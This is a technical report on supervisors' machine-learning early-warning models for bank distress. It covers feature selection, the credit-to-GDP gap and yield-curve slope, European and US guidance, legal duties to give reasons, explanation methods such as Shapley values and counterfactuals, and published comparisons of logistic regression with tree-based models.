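Selection methods handle correlated features differently. If two features are identical, the lasso can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing the fit or the penalty, so when they are nearly identical, small random variations in the data determine which one it keeps. Permutation importance can be low for both, because shuffling one leaves the other available to the model. Under stability selection, three measures of credit growth might each appear in a third of the runs and so miss a 75% cut-off, even though at least one of them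 appeared in nearly every run.

A ranking of individual features is a poor basis for saying that one measure of credit matters and another doesn't. The team can instead shuffle or remove all the credit measures together to see how much the group contributes, and count how often at least one of them is selected. It can then choose one measure to represent the group for practical reasons, such as earlier publication or fewer revisions.

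### Checking the direction of an effect

In a logistic regression, the reviewer compares the sign of each weight with the direction the team wrote down in advance. A pair of similar features often fails this check. If five-year credit growth has a weight of 1.4 and four-year growth a weight of −0.9, the model is partly using the difference between the two. The negative weight does not mean that credit growth makes banks safer, and its sign will probably change if the team drops five-year growth.

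A tree-based model has no single weight for each feature, so the reviewer can instead vary one feature while holding the others fixed and plot the predicted probability. The model is monotonic in capital if a higher capital ratio never raises the predicted risk. Common boosted-tree software can enforce this by rejecting any split that would break the rule. This prevents a few unusual banks in the training data from leading the model to treat 11% capital as riskier than 10%.

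A rule that fixes the direction of a feature's effect is wrong where the real relationship changes direction. Very fast loan growth can be a warning, but loans also shrink at banks that are already in trouble. An effect can also have a surprising sign because of the supervisor's own actions, for example if it made weak banks hold more capital.

Passing a sign check is weak evidence by itself, because about half of the ten noise indicators would have the expected sign by chance. The check is even weaker if nobody recorded the expected direction beforehand, because an economist can usually explain either result. For example, foreign ownership might protect a bank through a strong parent or expose it to a parent that withdraws funds.

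### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. In theory, when lending grows much faster than the economy for years, borrowers take on debts they can't repay once growth slows. Central banks use the gap in their early-warning work on countries. The Basel Committee also recommends it as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in a credit boom and can use in a downturn. *The credit gap as a real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (Msiska, Sikhosana and Vermeulen, 2026) describes a rule in which the buffer starts when the gap passes two percentage points and rises linearly to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches ten. A gap of six points would suggest a buffer of 1.25%. The Committee advises against following the rule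 mechanically.

The standard trend *τ* comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which balances closeness to the data *y* against smoothness:

$$\min_{\tau}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\tau_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t=3}^{T}\big[(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})-(\tau_{t-1}-\tau_{t-2})\big]^2$$

*λ* sets the smoothness, and the Basel value is 400,000. Economists normally use 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. Drehmann and Yetman explain that credit cycles last about four times as long, and multiplying 1,600 by 4⁴ gives roughly 400,000. In the one-sided version, the authority reruns the filter each quarter on the data available so far and keeps only the latest value.

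The latest value of the credit gap is the least certain. When credit has been rising, the filter cannot separate a boom from a lasting change. If credit keeps growing, later estimates of the trend include more of the rise, and the gap first estimated for that date shrinks or turns negative. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because the trend was re-estimated rather than because the data were corrected.

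Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, studied 43 countries and found that the gap's initial sign later changed 37% of the time. When later data changed the suggested buffer, the average change was 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, which is large for a buffer that peaks at 2.5%. Belgium's gap pointed to a need for extra capital from the mid-1990s to 2005, but later estimates put credit well below trend in those years. Quast proposes using the two-year change in the credit-to-GDP ratio instead, because it never requires re-estimating a trend.

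Drehmann and Yetman accept many of the criticisms of the filter but argue that a gap is only an indicator and should be judged by how well it predicts crises. They compared the standard gap with five-year changes and with a regression-based gap in 41 economies from 1970 to 2017. The regression-based gap did slightly better when they estimated one set of weights for all countries, but poorly when they estimated each country separately. Any of the measures would give a policymaker wrong signals for about three years in ten, and Drehmann and Yetman estimate that using the best one would add only one more correct quarter in ten years. VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* also defends the standard gap, on the grounds that making signals more stable seems to weaken early warning.

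The two sides are partly answering different questions. An early-warning model trained on real-time estimates of the gap receives the same kind of estimate when it is used, so later revisions to the trend do not make its forecasts less accurate. Revisions are a bigger problem for a capital buffer, because the authority may have to defend it after the gap that justified it has been revised away.

Hindsight is a problem for both uses. Quast argues that the gap's designers built it partly to capture American crises whose outcome they already knew, which amounts to selecting the feature on the full sample. But Drehmann and Yetman trace the same gap, with the same smoothing value, to a 2002 paper by Borio and Lowe, so the 2008 crisis was at least partly a fair test. The smoothing value has weaker support. In *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, Kauko and Tölö (2019) used nearly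 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much lower value predicted banking crises best.

Most of these studies use revised data cut off at each date, and only a few use the figures that policymakers saw at the time. Msiska and colleagues collected the original South African figures back to 2000. The authorities later revised GDP upwards, so the credit-to-GDP ratio looked five to ten percentage points higher at the time than it does now. The one-sided gap still tracked the full-sample gap well and correctly predicted 75% of turning points in the financial cycle since 1980. Msiska and colleagues consider it reliable enough to guide South Africa's buffer, though they tested it against turning points, which are more common than banking crises, and against a full-sample gap, a benchmark that Quast distrusts.

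Some countries lack the data to estimate a reliable trend. Slovakia's central bank, NBS, published a standardised gap of −14.34% for the end of 2024 but said it was not meaningful for setting the buffer because the series was too short. A reviewer in such a country could accept the theory behind the gap but reject the gap itself and ask the team for a simpler measure of credit growth.

### The slope of the yield curve

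The slope of the yield curve is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. Banks borrow mostly for short periods and lend for longer ones, so a flat or inverted curve reduces their profits and may lead them to make riskier loans. *Machine learning for financial crisis prediction* (Joseph, 2019) links the slope to bank profitability, financial fragility and how investors perceive risk.

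Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, trained early-warning models for the Bank of England on data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. They ranked the features with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. Credit growth and the slope of the yield curve, both domestic and global, were the most important predictors, and a flat or inverted curve was the most worrying.

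The slope is easier to defend on timing than the credit gap, because market rates are available daily and are rarely revised. The global slope is more suspect because, like the oil price in the earlier example, a flexible model can use it to identify the date. Leaving out the whole crisis period and checking whether the slope still ranks highly would help to show whether this is happening.

### Theory or algorithm

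One reason to justify features economically is that crises are rare. A dataset with 20 bank failures cannot reliably show which of 200 candidate features predict failure, and theory adds knowledge from outside the dataset about how banks fund themselves and make losses. A feature with a known mechanism is also more likely to remain predictive when conditions change, and it gives examiners a specific mechanism to investigate. *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023) reports a similar argument from industry. It was published by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common banking rules for the European Union, and respondents to the EBA's consultation said that consistency with economic theory can help a model work on new data.

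But experts form their theories from past crises too, and they tend to think about one feature at a time. Joseph described the yield-curve result as new and interesting, and a team that allowed only the accepted measures of credit booms would have missed it. Requiring a rationale can also achieve little if the team writes it after seeing which features performed best.

Someone who insists on theory should be willing to accept an unexplained feature if it predicts crises that happened after the team chose it, in more than one country, and no better-understood feature does as well. Someone who trusts the algorithm should accept a short list of features fixed in advance if it does equally well in a recursive test that repeats the algorithm's whole search at each date. Lang and colleagues' two recursive tests do not resolve this disagreement, because the researchers used data from the whole period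 to choose the better-scoring fixed list.

With so few crises, comparing a wide search with a short list of features will most likely show no clear difference in how well they predict. That would favour the short list, because it is easier to check and the main argument for a wide search is better prediction. The two approaches can also be combined. Some banks told the EBA that they use random forests and boosted trees to find candidate features, and respondents wanted people to check that the chosen features were complete and made business sense.

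### What the guidance asks of banks

The EBA's recommendations concern the models banks use to calculate capital requirements for credit risk. Banks should avoid an excessive number of features, features with no significant predictive information, and complexity that does not significantly improve prediction. For each feature, the bank should analyse its relationship with the output while holding the others fixed, measure its overall weight, and assess whether the relationship makes economic sense. If a non-financial variable is significant, the EBA expects the bank to find out how it affects the borrower's finances and whether a financial variable would work equally well.

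The ECB (2026) takes a similar position in its guide to banks' internal models. The more features a model has, the more justification the bank needs, and both the model and its features need an economic rationale. Banks should consult experts from the business when selecting features. Neither authority sets a maximum number of features or says how large a gain in performance justifies extra complexity, so a bank and its supervisor can still disagree about whether 80 features are too many.

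SR 26-2, the American guidance, contains almost nothing on the subject beyond a general reference to inputs and data selection. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies name complexity as a source of risk but do not ask for an economic reason for each feature or a check on the direction of its effect. If a bank found that the hour at which people apply for a loan predicts default, the European texts would require it to look for the financial reason and try to replace the feature with a better-understood one. Under SR 26-2, good test results and a comparison with another model might be enough.

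These texts do not cover supervisors' own models. For those, the toolkit by Bains and colleagues does not include a check on the sign of each feature's effect. An authority could adapt one from the EBA's recommendation that banks write a plain summary of a model's key features and their main relationships with its predictions. For a model built on 20 failures, the summary should also list the features that the team tried and dropped.

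## Explaining a model's output

A summary of a model's features describes how the model works in general, but an examiner about to visit a bank also needs to know why the model flagged that bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing about banks' models, call an account of the whole model a global explanation and an account of a single output a local one. They distinguish explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output, from interpretability, the extent to which a person can follow how it did so. The US standards institute NIST does the reverse, associating explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why".

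### Who needs an explanation

Suppose a supervisor's early-warning model puts a bank's risk of distress at 15%. The analyst deciding whether to inspect needs to know which figures raised the estimate, because a misreported capital ratio can raise it just as a real fall in capital would. The explanation may also help examiners decide what to look at first. The board that approves action against the bank needs to know whether the model generally produces sensible results and when it tends to fail. The bank wants to know what it can dispute or change. If the bank sues, a court has to decide whether the supervisor gave adequate reasons.

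In their toolkit for supervisors' own models, Bains and colleagues write that an explanation good enough for a head of supervision may not be enough for a data scientist. They also want more explainability for models on which more depends, such as stress-test models. The Cambridge SupTech Lab points out that building a model in-house gives an authority control over it but does not make a neural network any easier to follow.

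### The duty to give reasons

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its main duty to explain itself comes from *Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (2013), Article 22 of the EU regulation that made it a bank supervisor. The ECB must give reasons for its decisions. Before it imposes a measure such as a higher capital requirement, it must let the bank comment, and it may base its decision only on objections the bank was able to comment on. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the bank afterwards. The bank may see the ECB's file, except for confidential information.

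Article 22 does not mention models. But if the ECB based a capital requirement partly on a model's score, the score would presumably be one of the reasons for the decision, and the bank would need to know enough about it to respond.

An alarm usually leads to an inspection first, and the ECB has more freedom there. In *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022), a Latvian bank challenged an inspection. The General Court held that the ECB did not need to suspect a breach or hear the bank beforehand, because an inspection only gathers information. The ECB still had to give reasons. The court found them sufficient, partly because the bank already knew the background from decisions Latvia's own supervisor had taken about its credit risks in 2016 and 2017. The bank appealed, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal as inadmissible in *Case C‑99/23 P* (2025), so the ruling stands.

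The ruling suggests that the ECB could inspect a bank because a model flagged it, without first justifying the model to the bank. However, PNB Banka had a long record of breaches. A bank with a clean record and a high score would know much less about why the ECB had chosen it, and the court did not have to consider such a case.

The same bank also contested the loss of its licence. In *Case C‑102/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the ECB did not have to describe how its Governing Council had approved the decision, because the bank could understand the reasons and judge their merits without that information, and the courts could review them. By the same test, the ECB would probably not have to mention a model that only prompted an inspection, as long as the decision was based on what the inspectors found.

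The closest case to a model trained on other banks' data involves a different authority, the Single Resolution Board, and no machine learning. The board deals with failing banks in the euro area and charges banks for a common fund. It uses confidential data to calculate each bank's charge, which depends on how risky the bank is compared with the others. The General Court had ruled that a German bank, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, was entitled to enough information to verify its charge. The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, disagreed in *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), because the full figures would reveal other banks' business secrets. It held that a bank needs the method of calculation and enough information to understand, in essence, how the authority took its situation into account relative to the others.

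The court still annulled the decision as it applied to the German bank. The board had sorted banks into groups, called bins. It could have published the limits of each bin without exposing anyone's data, but it had not. The court added that judges can ask to see the confidential figures.

An authority that uses an early-warning model could similarly disclose the features, the alarm threshold and the range of each feature across banks. But a bank can follow the board's formula step by step, whereas a printout of a random forest's 500 decision trees would disclose the method without making it understandable to almost anyone. A court applying the same test would probably also expect an explanation of how the bank's own figures led to its score.

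In *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, Azzutti and Magalhães Batista argue that giving reasons for a decision lets people understand, challenge and review it. They propose rules for the ECB's own AI that would be stricter for more opaque and autonomous systems, and would also depend on a system's purpose and the kind of data it uses. They would ban systems that supervisors cannot meaningfully control or understand, which current law does not do.

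Banks can also ask the ECB's internal review board to re-examine a decision. The ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, a retrospective on the board's first ten years, reports that the EU courts have recognised the board's role in whether a decision gives adequate reasons. An explanation missing from the original decision might therefore still count if it appears in the board's opinion.

### Models a person can read

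The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read directly. Imagine an early-warning model with only two features: whether a bank's lending has grown fast, and whether the yield curve is flat. Its estimates of distress risk are:

| | Normal yield curve | Flat yield curve |
|---|---|---|
| Normal credit growth | 2% | 4% |
| High credit growth | 5% | 15% |

A decision tree built from these two questions contains only these four estimates, so the table explains it completely. Larger trees are harder to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes, and a tree with three levels of questions already has seven. If a supervisor has 20 distress cases, each of that tree's eight endpoints will contain two or three on average, so the estimates will be rough, and replacing a few banks in the data could change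 the first question.

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Logistic regression is a generalized additive model in which each input's curve is a straight line. In the general version, the curve for loan growth can fall and then rise, so both shrinking and very fast-growing banks look risky. A reviewer can plot each curve and check whether its shape makes sense.

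Like logistic regression, an additive model misses the effects of combinations of features unless the builder adds terms for them. If it matches the first three figures in the table, it gives the bank with both warning signs 9.7% instead of 15%. A term for that pair, shown as a small table, would correct the estimate. But twenty features form 190 pairs, so the model stays readable only if the builder adds just a few of these terms.

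A model with a simple formula can still be hard to interpret. In a logistic regression on 60 overlapping ratios, many of the visible weights partly cancel each other out, like those on four-year and five-year credit growth in the earlier example.

### Explanations added afterwards

A random forest or neural network needs a separate method, applied after training, to explain its outputs. British financial firms most often used feature importance and Shapley values for this, according to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

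Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a model, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this bank's predicted risk and a baseline. For feature *j* in a set *N* of *n* features, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big]$$

*v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* have this bank's values. The square brackets contain the change in *v* from adding feature *j* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

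The two-feature model makes this easy to calculate. The baseline is 2%, and the bank with high credit growth and a flat yield curve has a risk of 15%. There are two orders in which to add the features:

| Order | Credit growth adds | Yield curve adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit growth first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Yield curve first | 15 − 4 = 11 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

Credit growth accounts for 7 percentage points of the 13-point difference and the yield curve for the other 6. Shapley values always add up to the full difference.

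The shares are still easy to misread. A bank that learns that credit growth contributes 7 points may expect its score to fall from 15% to 8% if its lending slows, but the score would fall to 4%. Credit growth alone adds 3 points, the flat curve alone adds 2, and the combination adds another 8. The Shapley calculation splits those 8 points equally between the two features, and the final figures do not show the split. An analyst who wants to know whether two features are dangerous together has to calculate the combined effect separately.

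The shares also depend on the baseline and the scale. If the analyst compares the same bank only with other fast-growing banks in normal times, the baseline is 5%, credit growth contributes nothing and the yield curve contributes 10 points. Both sets of shares are correct, but they explain differences from different baselines. Software for boosted trees often reports Shapley values in log-odds, the scale on which the additive model above adds its curves. On that scale, the combination accounts for about a quarter of the difference, compared with 8 of 13 points on the probability scale.

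With 20 features, the formula covers more than a million combinations. Software uses shortcuts for decision trees and usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations for other models.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model near one bank with a simple one:

1. Create several thousand artificial banks by slightly changing the real bank's figures.
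2. Run the complicated model on all of them.
3. Give more weight to the artificial banks that are most like the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear regression with a few features, to the complicated model's outputs.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. They might show that, for banks like this one, each extra percentage point of uninsured deposits adds 0.2 points of risk. The weights describe how the score changes when a figure changes slightly, whereas Shapley values divide up the bank's whole score.

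A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the features that would change the outcome. If *t* is the alarm threshold and *d* measures how far apart two sets of figures are, the method looks for

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat p(x') < t$$

With the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example, normal credit growth would lower the bank's risk to 4% and end the alarm, while a normal yield curve would lower it only to 5%. This is probably the easiest kind of explanation for a bank to understand, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it suits ordinary customers better than technical accounts do. The analyst should limit the search to things the bank can change, which excludes the yield curve.

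A bank can also use a counterfactual to avoid being flagged without becoming safer. If it learns that a slightly lower loan total would put it below the threshold, it could sell some loans just before the end of the quarter and buy them back afterwards. The authority may therefore want to give its own analysts a precise counterfactual but give the bank a more general explanation.

### Where these explanations fail

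Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of the methods used to explain banks' models. The methods have the same limitations when applied to a supervisor's model.

An explanation may not match what the model does. Suppose an analyst explains a random forest with a small tree that imitates it, and reports that the two agree on 89% of banks. In the earlier example of 1,000 bank-years, the model flagged 114 and did not flag the other 886, so a tree that never flagged a bank would agree with the model 89% of the time and explain none of its flags. The analyst should therefore measure agreement separately for the banks the model flagged. For LIME, the analyst should check how closely the simple model's outputs match the complicated model's for the artificial banks.

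**Instability.** A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Decision trees are prone to this because their outputs jump at cut-offs. Suppose a model's risk estimate rises sharply when capital falls below 8%, and a bank has 8.2%. LIME will give capital no weight if it samples only banks between 8.1% and 8.3%, but capital may be the most important feature if it samples banks between 7% and 9%. LIME also draws its artificial banks at random, so two runs can give different answers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found that methods that alter the inputs are less stable than methods based on gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes with each input. Tree models have no useful gradients, so a supervisor with a random forest cannot switch to those methods. It can rerun the explanation with different random seeds and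 slightly rounded inputs, and ignore any reason that appears only some of the time.

An explanation that holds for one bank or dataset may not hold for others. A local explanation of a model's output for a small savings bank is little help in understanding its output for an investment bank. Global explanations can also fail to generalise if the model is overfitted. A team can check for this by calculating them on the held-out data in each cross-validation fold and seeing whether the same features matter each time. If uninsured deposits rank first in the fold that contains 2009 and ninth in all the others, their high rank is specific to that year's crisis.

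There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Two methods can disagree even when neither contains an error, as Shapley values and counterfactuals did about how much credit growth mattered. Bordt and colleagues (2022), whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, argue that this makes such methods unsuitable when the parties have opposing interests, because whoever produces the explanation can choose the most convenient one. Supervisors and banks often have opposing interests. For example, an authority defending a capital requirement and a bank challenging it could each calculate Shapley values with a different baseline. The authority can reduce this problem by fixing the method, baseline and scale in its documentation before the model scores any bank.

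An explanation can sound right and still hide what the model does. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that someone can construct a misleading explanation that increases people's trust in a black-box model. One way is to leave out a feature that people would object to and mention another that is closely correlated with it. Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this stated reasoning does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. A supervisor who asks a language model why it marked a set of board minutes as worrying should therefore check the passages it cites and not rely on its account of its reasoning.

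Correlated features are a particular problem for Shapley values because the calculation has to fill in values for the features that are not yet in the set. One approach draws these values at random from other banks. This can create impossible cases, such as a bank whose loans grew every year but grew by 60% over four years and only 10% over five. No such bank was in the training data, so the model's output for it may be meaningless, but that output is still included in the average.

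The other approach fills in only values that are consistent with what is already known. It avoids impossible banks, but gives credit to features the model does not use. Suppose the table's builder adds a second measure of credit growth that is always identical to the first, and the model ignores it. The risk estimates do not change, but the Shapley values do:

| Feature | Without the copy | With the copy |
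|---|---|---|
| Credit growth | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Copy of credit growth | – | 2.8 |
| Yield curve | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The yield curve is now the most important feature, with a larger share than the two credit measures combined. As with the selection methods in the previous section, it helps to group closely related features. If the calculation treats the two credit measures as one feature, the shares return to 7 and 6.

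### Whether the model is right

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong. A model built on the ten noise indicators described earlier would also have Shapley values, and they would add up exactly to each bank's score. If a model relies on a leak, such as the full-year inspection count described earlier, the Shapley values will correctly show that inspections contributed a lot to the score. This may help someone discover the leak, but it is not evidence that the bank is weak.

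An explanation also does not show that one thing causes another. A flat yield curve may raise the model's risk estimate because it squeezes banks' profits, or because central banks tend to raise short-term rates late in a boom, when borrowers are already overstretched. The model's predictions and the Shapley values could be the same in both cases. Counterfactuals are especially easy to misread as causal. "Your risk would be 4% if your lending had grown more slowly" describes how the model's output would change. If the bank's problem is poor loans it has already made, slower growth next year will not repair them.

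Shapley regressions address a narrower question, which is whether an effect that the model learned is statistically reliable. Joseph, a Bank of England researcher, proposed the method in 2019. The analyst first calculates the Shapley values for cases that the team did not use to train the model, and then uses them as the inputs of an ordinary regression on what really happened. For an early-warning model, with *y* equal to 1 for distress, this is a logistic regression:

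$$\log\frac{\Pr(y_i=1)}{1-\Pr(y_i=1)}=\alpha+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,\phi_j(x_i)$$

If the Shapley values are in log-odds, a coefficient *β* of 1 means a feature's contributions were about the right size. A coefficient near zero means they were unrelated to the outcomes, and one above 1 means the model understated the feature's effect. The usual standard errors and significance tests show how uncertain the estimate is. A noise indicator that passed feature selection by chance should have a coefficient near zero on new data, so the method can detect a mistake that Shapley values alone would not reveal.

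In *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2023) compared several models on unseen data, used Shapley values to find which features drove the forecasts and the shape of each feature's effect, and then ran a Shapley regression. When they forecast changes in US unemployment a year ahead, flexible models did better than linear ones. The workflow also revealed nonlinear effects, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe as economically meaningful. Buckmann and Joseph found the best balance between performance and interpretability when experts chose a small set of features.

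Unemployment is measured every month, whereas a supervisor may have data on only 20 bank failures. A common rule of thumb is that a logistic regression needs about ten distress cases for each coefficient, so 20 failures would be enough to test two features. The problem is worse because failures cluster in crises. Shapley values for related features also tend to move together, which widens the standard errors, as it does in an ordinary regression. A supervisor could test two or three groups of features, such as capital, funding and credit growth, but probably not each of 30 features. Even a highly significant coefficient shows only that the model learned a real association.

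### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

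The participants in these experiments were not bank examiners, who know their subject and can look up the bank's file. The second result still points to a serious risk for supervisors, because an analyst's main job in this process is to catch the model's errors. An analyst who sees "high credit growth, flat yield curve" beside an alarm may stop looking for other reasons for it, including a typing error in the bank's return.

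An authority could test whether explanations help its examiners. It could give 40 examiners 20 old files each, some with only the model's score and some with the score and an explanation, and ask whether they would inspect the bank. The files should include banks that the model got wrong. If explanations help, examiners who see them should overrule the model more often when it is wrong, but not when it is right. The test would produce 800 decisions, far more than the number of bank failures, though the authority would have to disguise the files of well-known failures.

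### How much accuracy to give up

Bains and colleagues advise supervisors to prioritise simpler models, even if this reduces predictive power. They prefer a simpler model to a complex one with explanations attached when people with different levels of expertise depend on the model, and they warn that Shapley values and LIME are not a complete solution. An authority that can hardly explain a deep neural network should ask whether to use one. Bains and colleagues do not say how much predictive power supervisors should be willing to give up.

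Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* that the choice between accuracy and interpretability is often a false one. When the data consist of meaningful features in a table, as bank ratios do, Rudin finds that complex models often have no significant advantage after careful work on the features. Rudin also objects in principle to explaining a complex model after it is built. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that use a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

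Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would give banks more freedom to use complex models. They accept in principle that guidance could require inherently explainable models, or sufficiently informative explanation techniques, for critical activities. But they would allow limited exceptions for a complex model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and falls only slightly short of the explainability standard. They argue that a ban could stop banks from managing their risks as well as they can. They also cite a Dutch report on a requirement in the capital rules that a model's results be plausible and intuitive. A model can give an unexpected result and still estimate risk better than a traditional model, and a strict rule would exclude it.

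As safeguards for these exceptions, the bank would often test whether the model's outputs remain stable, sometimes with outside testers, and would monitor them in use. It might also need stronger human oversight and data controls, an automatic cut-off for extreme situations, and a plan to stop using the model quickly if it went wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing models that set a bank's own capital requirement only for certain kinds of loans, or setting a stricter floor under the resulting requirement. A floor limits the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, because the bank must hold a minimum amount of capital whatever the model's output.

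A bank can produce the evidence that an exception requires much more easily than a supervisor can. Suppose a bank tests two models on 5,000 defaults. The complex model catches 250 that the simple one misses, and misses 150 that the simple one catches. Its hit rate is only two percentage points higher, but if the defaults are reasonably independent, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. In the earlier example with 20 distress cases, a supervisor could not show a significant difference even if the challenger caught them all. If supervisors held their own early-warning models to this standard, hardly any complex model would qualify. This is a practical reason to start with the simple model, whether or not Rudin is right that little accuracy is lost.

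An authority can keep a complex model as a check on a simpler one. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. A supervisor could likewise use a readable model for its official ranking and run a random forest alongside it. If only the forest flags a bank, an analyst looks through the bank's accounts for a reason. If the analyst finds one, the authority can act on it and explain the decision to the bank without explaining the forest. If the analyst finds none, the authority can still ask the bank for more data or inspect it sooner, since neither step requires proof that the bank is weak.

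## How well early-warning models have predicted distress

Supervisors who choose a readable model, such as logistic regression, may give up some accuracy. The most detailed tests of this concern national banking crises, and two teams of central-bank researchers reached opposite conclusions. Beutel and colleagues, writing for Germany's Bundesbank, found that logistic regression did better than four machine-learning methods. Bluwstein and colleagues, most of them at the Bank of England, found that most machine-learning methods did better than logistic regression. All the results in this section concern the kind of model that supervisors run themselves, but most come from research versions rather than tools in daily use.

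### The Bundesbank comparison

Beutel and colleagues used data covering 22 crises in 15 rich countries. Thirteen of the crises began before the test period. They gave every method the same ten features, including credit, house prices, investment and the current account (roughly, a country's trade and investment income balance with the rest of the world). They tested logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. K-nearest neighbours finds the past quarters most similar to the current one and checks how many came before a crisis. A support vector machine draws a boundary, curved if necessary, between pre-crisis and calm quarters.

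The table compares each method's relative usefulness on the data used to fit it with its results in the recursive test:

| Method | Usefulness, fitted data | Usefulness, recursive test | Pre-crisis quarters flagged (of 60) | Calm quarters flagged (of 241) | AUROC, recursive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 | 45 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 | 18 | 42 | 0.54 |
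| K-nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 | 4 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 | 10 | 41 | 0.52 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 | 9 | 81 | 0.63 |

The random forest fitted the past data almost perfectly, but in the recursive test it was no more useful than flagging every quarter or flagging none. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

The forest did better with fewer features. When the team used only credit, house prices and share prices, the forest's AUROC was 0.73, close to logistic regression's 0.74. Logistic regression still had a higher usefulness score at its chosen threshold (0.37, compared with 0.25).

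Every method was worse than having no model when the only features were growth, inflation, interest rates and investment. Some of the AUROCs in this part of the study look wrong. The decision tree flagged 8 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters and 178 of the 241 calm ones, yet its reported AUROC is 0.82. A model that raised those alarms using a single threshold could not have an AUROC above 0.36. The team chose a new threshold each quarter, which might explain some of the difference, but the software may also have reversed the ranking of the quarters. The AUROCs for the ten-feature models are consistent with their alarms.

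Logistic regression with all ten features remained much more useful than the random forest when the team measured features as growth rates (usefulness of 0.49 against −0.05), dropped the 1970s (0.51 against −0.04) or used another crisis database (0.53 against 0.06). K-nearest neighbours, a machine-learning method, did beat logistic regression in one comparison that used only three features, measured as growth rates (0.29 against 0.24).

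These checks mostly repeat the same historical test. Of the nine crises in the main test period, eight began between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009, and the ninth was Italy's in 2011. The study therefore mainly shows which methods, trained on 13 earlier crises, would have detected the build-up to 2008. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that machine learning may do better on other, possibly larger, datasets. The abstract of the journal version, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, also reports that logistic regression performed better.

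### The Bank of England comparison

Bluwstein and colleagues used annual data going back to 1870. They excluded the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, each crisis year and the four years after it, and rows with missing data. That left 1,249 country-years, of which 95 came one or two years before one of 49 crises. The 12 features included credit growth and the slope of the yield curve, each measured both for the country and as an average of the other countries.

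The main test was five-fold cross-validation, repeated at least 100 times with different random folds. The two years before a given crisis always went in the same fold. The best method was extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest that tries random cut-offs when splitting the data instead of searching for the best ones. It had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.86 for the random forest, 0.83 for both the support vector machine and the neural network, 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.76 for a single decision tree.

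The gap between 0.87 and 0.82 corresponds to a large difference in false alarms. At a hit rate of 80%, the false-alarm rate was 18% for the extremely randomised trees and 31% for logistic regression. On these data, both models would correctly flag 76 pre-crisis years, but the trees would raise about 208 false alarms and logistic regression about 358. Of all the alarms raised, 27% would be correct for the trees and 18% for logistic regression.

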